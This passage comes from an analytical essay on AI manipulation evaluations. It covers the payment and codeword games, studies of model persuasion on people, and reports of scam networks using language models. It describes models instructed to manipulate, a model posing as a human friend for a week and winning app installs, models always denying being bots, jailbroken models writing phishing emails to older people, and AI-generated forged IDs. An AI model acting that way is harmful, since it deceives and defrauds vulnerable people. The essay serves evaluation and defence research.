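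The money results matter most for the payment game, and they are mixed. In the policy study, participants could give part of a bonus of about $3 to a non-profit that supported their view. This is the closest of the three to a donation in the game, and talking to the model made no clear difference. But the model's task was to change their opinion of the policy, not to get a donation. In the finance study, the model did make a difference, but participants were staking an extra bonus on their own investment plan, with a chance of doubling it, rather than giving money away.

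Telling the model to manipulate people made it use manipulative techniques much more often, but most of the outcomes were about the same. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its messages contained at least one of eight such techniques with these instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and maligning other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the conversation was already going badly.

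Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to simulated participants about the policies. It used manipulative techniques more often with them than with real people, and the researchers think this is probably because the two groups behave differently in conversation. A transcript of a game between models may therefore contain more manipulation than the same model would use on a person.

Participants' responses also varied by country. Those in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that validated a game against volunteers in one country would not know whether the result held in another.

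None of these experiments fully reproduces the codeword game. Akbulut and colleagues measured success by changes in belief and behaviour, not by whether participants could name what the model had been trying to get them to do. A human version of the codeword game would need to score both.

The study shows that a developer can test manipulation on people and use the results when it releases a model. Google DeepMind had already published some of the results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card. Anthropic has also run an experiment with people. According to Noels and colleagues, Durmus and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus's arguments on emerging policy issues were about as persuasive as those written by humans.

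### Models with scores of both kinds

To check a game against experiments with people, researchers need scores from both for the same models. OpenAI's September 2024 system card comes close, but its human participants only rated writing. Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't be used to rank models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* reports results for six models in both games, but its comparison with human decisions covers only court cases. Hackenburg and colleagues compared six models with human persuaders but did not report scores in either game.

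Two of those six models, the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o and Grok 4.20, do have published scores from elsewhere. Grok 4.20 won the codeword game 8% of the time, which xAI treated as reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues included it among the models that, taken together, changed people's opinions more than experienced canvassers and debating champions did.

The combined result isn't a refutation, because it doesn't establish how well Grok 4.20 did by itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best of the group. The models were also arguing openly for a policy, which xAI could say is persuasion and not manipulation. But a low score in the codeword game plainly didn't rule out the possibility that a model could persuade people better than experts do.

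Evidence about automated tests in general is not very encouraging. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, researchers have checked only some of these tests against people. Tests that grade arguments agreed strongly with human judgements, while tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour had mixed results. In their own check, which was of the first kind, GPT-4o picked the same winner as a human on 77% of 211 pairs of texts. Both of OpenAI's games are of the second kind, because they score what the target does.

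### A study that would test the link

A proper test would run each of a set of models against both a model target and people in the same task, then compare the two rankings. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite advice to use at least ten models for such comparisons. With fifteen, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be clearly more than luck. The set should include several strong models of similar ability, because otherwise a high correlation could mean only that tiny models do badly at everything.

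The codeword game is the easier of the two to run with people, because saying a word like "crate" does them no harm. Participants would play by the same rules as the model target, with the same 50 codewords, turn limit and judge. As a control, some of them should talk to a model with no codeword. With 200 people per model, or 3,000 for fifteen models, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. People would probably write shorter messages than a model target and say fewer codewords, but that wouldn't matter if the tested models ranked in the same order as they did against the model target.

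Researchers can't run the payment game on people in its current form, because that would mean cheating them. They could instead extend the charity experiment to model targets. A tested model would make the same honest appeal for Save the Children to people with a real £1 and to a target model with an imaginary one. This would test whether skill at honestly persuading a model carries over to people, but not whether skill at lying does.

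The number of people needed depends on how much the models differ. The margin of error that Hackenburg and colleagues report for the gap between Claude and the canvassers implies that individual donations varied with a standard deviation of roughly 43 pence. Suppose the fifteen models' true average donations had a standard deviation of 5 pence. The reliability of the human ranking with *n* people per model would then be about

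5² / (5² + 43² / *n*).

To reach 0.90, the level that Dementaviciute and colleagues aimed for in their own tests, the study would need about 670 people per model, or 10,000 in all, as many as Google DeepMind used to study a single model. Paying participants £12 an hour for 20 minutes each, plus the £1 bonus, would cost about £50,000. If the models differed twice as much, a quarter as many people would be enough.

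The researchers should count refusals separately in both halves of the study, since a single refusal can spoil a correlation. They should also run part of the human experiment with the models' messages limited to human length and speed, because a developer would need to know if the game predicted success with people only with those limits or only without them.

The correlation of 0.7 that Dementaviciute and colleagues use as their standard is a reasonable but modest target here. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means that when one model beats another in the game, it also does better with people about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. A result of 0.7 from only fifteen models would also be imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. Doubling the number of models would narrow the interval only to between 0.45 and 0.85. The game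 should also predict the human results better than an ordinary test of knowledge and reasoning does.

A good correlation wouldn't be enough for a developer that wants to use a low score as reassurance. Suppose the model that is best at persuading people ranks thirteenth out of fifteen in the game, and the other fourteen keep the same order in both rankings. The correlation is 0.72, which passes the standard, but the low score would falsely reassure the developer about the most dangerous model in the set.

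## What the games leave out about manipulating people

Even if a game predicted how models would rank in an experiment with people, the experiment would still be a short conversation with low stakes. Criminals who use language models have more time, more tools and more victims to choose from. The table lists what the two games leave out.

| In real cases | In the games |
|---|---|
| Trust built over weeks | One short conversation |
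| Loss of real money | Imaginary dollars or a harmless word |
| A choice of victims | The same target model every time |
| False identities backed by pictures, voices and documents | Text only |
| Knowledge of the victim | A stranger, known at most to have come into money |
| Hundreds of attempts at once | An average over separate games |
| Pressure from several accounts | One tested model |
| Dependence, fear or changed beliefs | No measurement |

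### Trust built over weeks

Time matters most in romance-baiting, a scam in which someone befriends or courts a victim online for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff then took over and extracted the money.

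The payment game tests only that last job. The insiders said it is also the job operators are least willing to give to a machine, because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Operators already use models for the earlier work. All 34 insiders who answered questions about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win someone's trust by itself. They had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a model posing as a person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, wrote most of its messages. The 22 volunteers who finished believed both partners were human, and they reported significantly more trust in the model. On the last day, each partner asked them to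 install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of them and the human partners with 18%.

That gap is only about six people. Chance would produce such an uneven split about 3% of the time if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app. Real scammers have far more practice than the human partners had. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models outperform scammers, but it shows that a model could keep up a false friendship for a week.

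This took abilities that neither game requires. The researchers' software summarised each day's chat for the model, so it could refer to earlier conversations, and decided when it should break a silence. The model still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, but recovered with excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." A model could be very good at getting ten dollars in eight messages and much worse at this, or the reverse.

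### Real loss

Losing real money can make people more careful than GPT-4o is with its imaginary $100, but it can also trap them. In romance-baiting scams, victims see small gains, which they can often withdraw, and only later face pressure to invest large sums. Gressel and colleagues report that losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a network that used smaller steps. The network, which OpenAI calls "Date Bait" and traces to Cambodia, ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Victims paid for a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. In one letter, the network demanded 20.5 million rupiah, more than a thousand dollars, to correct a data error it had invented, and promised a bonus in return.

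Someone who has paid for four tasks may pay for a fifth in the hope of getting their money back. The payment game leaves out this motive, because GPT-4o starts every game with a full $100 and no history. The game could therefore overstate how readily people make a first payment and understate how much they go on to lose.

### Choosing vulnerable victims

Older people are a common target for fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures of nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024. Heiding and Lermen sent phishing emails written by language models to 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The success rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268).

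Heiding and Lermen didn't test a younger group or emails written by people, so their results don't show that older people are easier to fool or that models write better phishing emails than people do. Clicking also doesn't mean that someone would have paid. But one person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

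The results don't reliably rank the models either. Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails and OpenAI's got none from 33. If the eight clicks had fallen at random among the 124 emails, all of them would have landed on Meta's about 8% of the time. The test also used only nine different emails from five chatbots, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025), so one appealing offer could account for much of the difference, just as one easy codeword can raise a win rate.

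A swindler can choose targets who are easier to fool than the average person. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers used the first few conversations to learn a target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. They dropped people who had little money or kept raising doubts, and spent their time on those who seemed lonely and trusting.

Another network in OpenAI's report, "False Witness", looked for people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms that could recover their losses and asked for a 15% fee in advance. The FBI has warned that this scam targets vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

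The payment rate can't measure how well a model chooses victims, because the con artist has to play against whichever target it gets. A model that gets money from 5% of targets might still be dangerous if it can recognise that 5% after two messages. Developers could test this by giving the con artist a hundred targets with different instructions and too few messages to work on them all.

### False identities

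The con artist in the payment game can claim to run a dog shelter, but it can't send a photograph of the dogs. The scammers behind "False Witness" used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, whose members generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

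Scammers can also fake their faces. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders in the romance-baiting interviews described using synthetic media, such as face-swapping software for the short video calls in which a victim checks that the person is real. None of these cases shows how much a forged card or a fake face adds to a scam's success. But in Squire's test, a suspicious buyer paid every time Kimi K3 invented a phone number, so even a small piece of false evidence can remove an objection.

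In the WhatsApp experiment, the most important false claim was that the partner was human. Gressel and colleagues also gave three models the same instructions to pose as a person and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. Every answer was a denial. The payment and codeword scores don't measure how convincingly a model can pass for a person, because its partner is another model.

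### Knowledge of the victim

OpenAI describes a romance-baiting network that often looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine and approached them by replying to their Facebook posts about golf. The more the victims wrote, the more information the scammers could use. Some of the insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study pasted a victim's entire chat history into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that fitted it.

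In the payment game, the con artist can't mention personal details about the target, such as an interest in golf or a recent divorce, unless the target brings them up. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model uses such details.

Such details don't guarantee success, though. Another group of users, probably in China, used ChatGPT to personalise consulting invitations to American state officials and policy analysts with public information about them. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's report, reports no evidence that anyone accepted.

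### Very many attempts

The money that a fraud takes depends on more than its success rate:

money taken = number of attempts × share of people who pay × average loss

A con artist with a payment rate of 1% finds as many victims in 10,000 conversations as one with a payment rate of 50% finds in 200. The games measure the payment rate and, through the extraction rate, something like the average loss, but they don't measure the number of attempts.

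Automation can considerably raise the number of people scammers deal with at once. The "Date Bait" scam placed advertisements on social media that led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers took over later. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

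The number of attempts also depends on factors unrelated to the model. OpenAI thinks advertisements were a key reason that "Date Bait" found victims. In a Russian influence operation, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same generated batch got almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. Cost is another limit. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model, but prices have been falling.

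A model can help with all this without being good at deceiving people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that banned users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, and that a growing number seemed to use several models. The "False Witness" scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims, which a model could do well even if it scored zero in both games.

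### Pressure from several accounts

On the "Date Bait" platform, a feed of generated announcements congratulated invented clients on completing their tasks and winning prizes. The receptionist passed each victim to a second character, a "mentor", who pressed him to continue. It therefore seemed to the victim that he was dealing with a whole community.

Influence operations do something similar in public. Help Net Security reproduces six posts from six X accounts, all matching comments that a single ChatGPT account had generated in one batch. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms.

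Several voices can be more persuasive than one because people may treat them as independent evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the dog shelter is real, or odds of 1 to 4. A supporter's message that is twice as likely if the shelter is real as if it is fake should raise the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If three accounts send similar messages and the reader treats them as independent, the odds double three times, to 2 to 1, or 67%. But if one person wrote all three messages, the second and third add no further evidence.

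That is only a calculation, and a group of fake accounts may reach very few people. In one Russian operation, most of the Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and little interaction. Still, neither game tests whether a model can keep several characters consistent and make them seem independent, because the tested model plays only one character.

### Harm besides words and money

One volunteer in the WhatsApp experiment said that talking to the model was "almost addictive". Another, after learning the truth, wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." These comments suggest that a model can matter to someone within a week, though two comments can't show how often people become attached or for how long, and the researchers had told everyone to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. In the payment game, a victim who confided in a false friend for a month and then refused to pay would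 count as a complete failure for the con artist.

Scammers also cut people off from help. The network in OpenAI's July report told targets to keep conversations secret, and "False Witness" used bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help.

The codeword game rewards a model only for getting its target to say something, but some manipulators want their targets to stop speaking. For example, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described a campaign against dissidents and other critics. According to those reports, the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its methods included impersonating American officials to intimidate people. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these claims.

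Changed beliefs are easier to measure, as the experiments on political opinions showed, but neither of OpenAI's games measures them.

### Whether the scores are lower bounds

These omissions don't necessarily mean that the games understate the danger, though OpenAI's caution that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" may seem to support that view.

The caution is right about ability in the game. Let *w*(*s*, *t*) be a model's success rate with set-up *s*, meaning its instructions and software, against target *t*. OpenAI tried one set-up or a few, and the best of those can't beat the best of all possible set-ups:

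*w*(set-up tested, GPT-4o) ≤ highest *w*(*s*, GPT-4o) over every *s*

Luck aside, a model's published score can be far below what it could achieve against GPT-4o. Gressel and colleagues found that they couldn't just connect volunteers to a model with fixed instructions, because its instant replies and failure to start conversations would have revealed that it wasn't human. They had to build software that added pauses, typing errors and a memory.

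But the formula has GPT-4o on both sides. A score would be a lower bound on success with people only if people were at least as easy to fool as GPT-4o in the same game, and OpenAI gives no evidence that they are.

GPT-4o gave GPT-4.5 money in 57% of payment games, but this doesn't show that at least 57% of strangers would pay, because GPT-4o may be easier to fool than people are. People can also ignore a message, which the target in the public version can't do by default. The older volunteers clicked on fewer than 5% of the emails they received, although it is harder to win someone over with an unsolicited email than in a conversation.

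GPT-4o may be harder to fool in the codeword game than a person, because it still has the whole conversation available when it guesses the word at the end, while a person would have to remember it. The guessing rule also makes the game stricter than real fraud. After the WhatsApp experiment, the researchers told the volunteers that one of their partners had been a model, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. By then, nearly half had installed the app the model recommended. The codeword game would count most of those conversations as losses for the manipulator, because the targets worked out the trick once they knew there was one. A fraud victim who works it out at that point has already lost the money.

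A low score is also less reassuring if it is only a "lower bound" on what the model can do. If better software could raise the score substantially, a win rate of 8% doesn't show that the model would always do badly. xAI argues that a poor result makes significant risk unlikely, but that would require an upper bound on the model's ability to manipulate people, not just other models.

### The games as a first screen

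The best argument for the games is that developers could use them as an early warning of which model versions need a study with people, even if the games aren't realistic. A developer produces many versions of a model and can't run a large study with people on each one. OpenAI ran its automated risk tests throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the version it launched. The WhatsApp experiment, by contrast, took a week of conversation per volunteer and lost ten of its 32 participants before the end.

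The games are consistent enough for this. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran the first fifth of their games twice, the two rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.84 in the payment game and 0.81 in the codeword game, which used only ten codewords. Fairly small changes can also be detected. With 1,000 payment games for each of two versions, and payment rates near 50%, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

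A screening test doesn't need every feature of real fraud. Swindlers can supply the advertisements, fake accounts and stolen photographs themselves, and these might help every model about equally. If so, leaving them out wouldn't change which model came first. Remembering a victim's life for a month, using personal details well and recognising who is lonely depend much more on the model. Two versions of a model with the same payment rate in a game could differ greatly in these skills.

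Anyone who uses the scores as a screen must therefore assume that the target, the instructions and the turn limit stay the same, because otherwise a rise in scores might not come from the tested model. They must also assume that the model is trying, since a refusal can hide its ability, and that the target is hard enough to fool that a better manipulator can still score higher.

The most demanding assumption is that models that become better at manipulating people also become better at the game. How closely the two must move together depends on how many misses the developer can accept. Suppose it sends the top-scoring quarter of its versions on to a study with people, hoping to catch the tenth that manipulate people best. If both abilities follow a normal distribution, the screen would catch these shares of them:

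| Correlation between the game and success with people | Share of the most manipulative tenth caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.17 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 76% |

The middle value is roughly the correlation between the two games. If the correlation with manipulating people were equally weak, the screen would do little better than choosing versions at random. At a correlation of 0.7, the screen would be useful but would still miss about one in four of the versions the developer most wants to find.

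A developer can check for misses by also including a few randomly chosen low-scoring versions in the study with people. If these are as manipulative as the high-scoring ones, the game isn't working as a screen.
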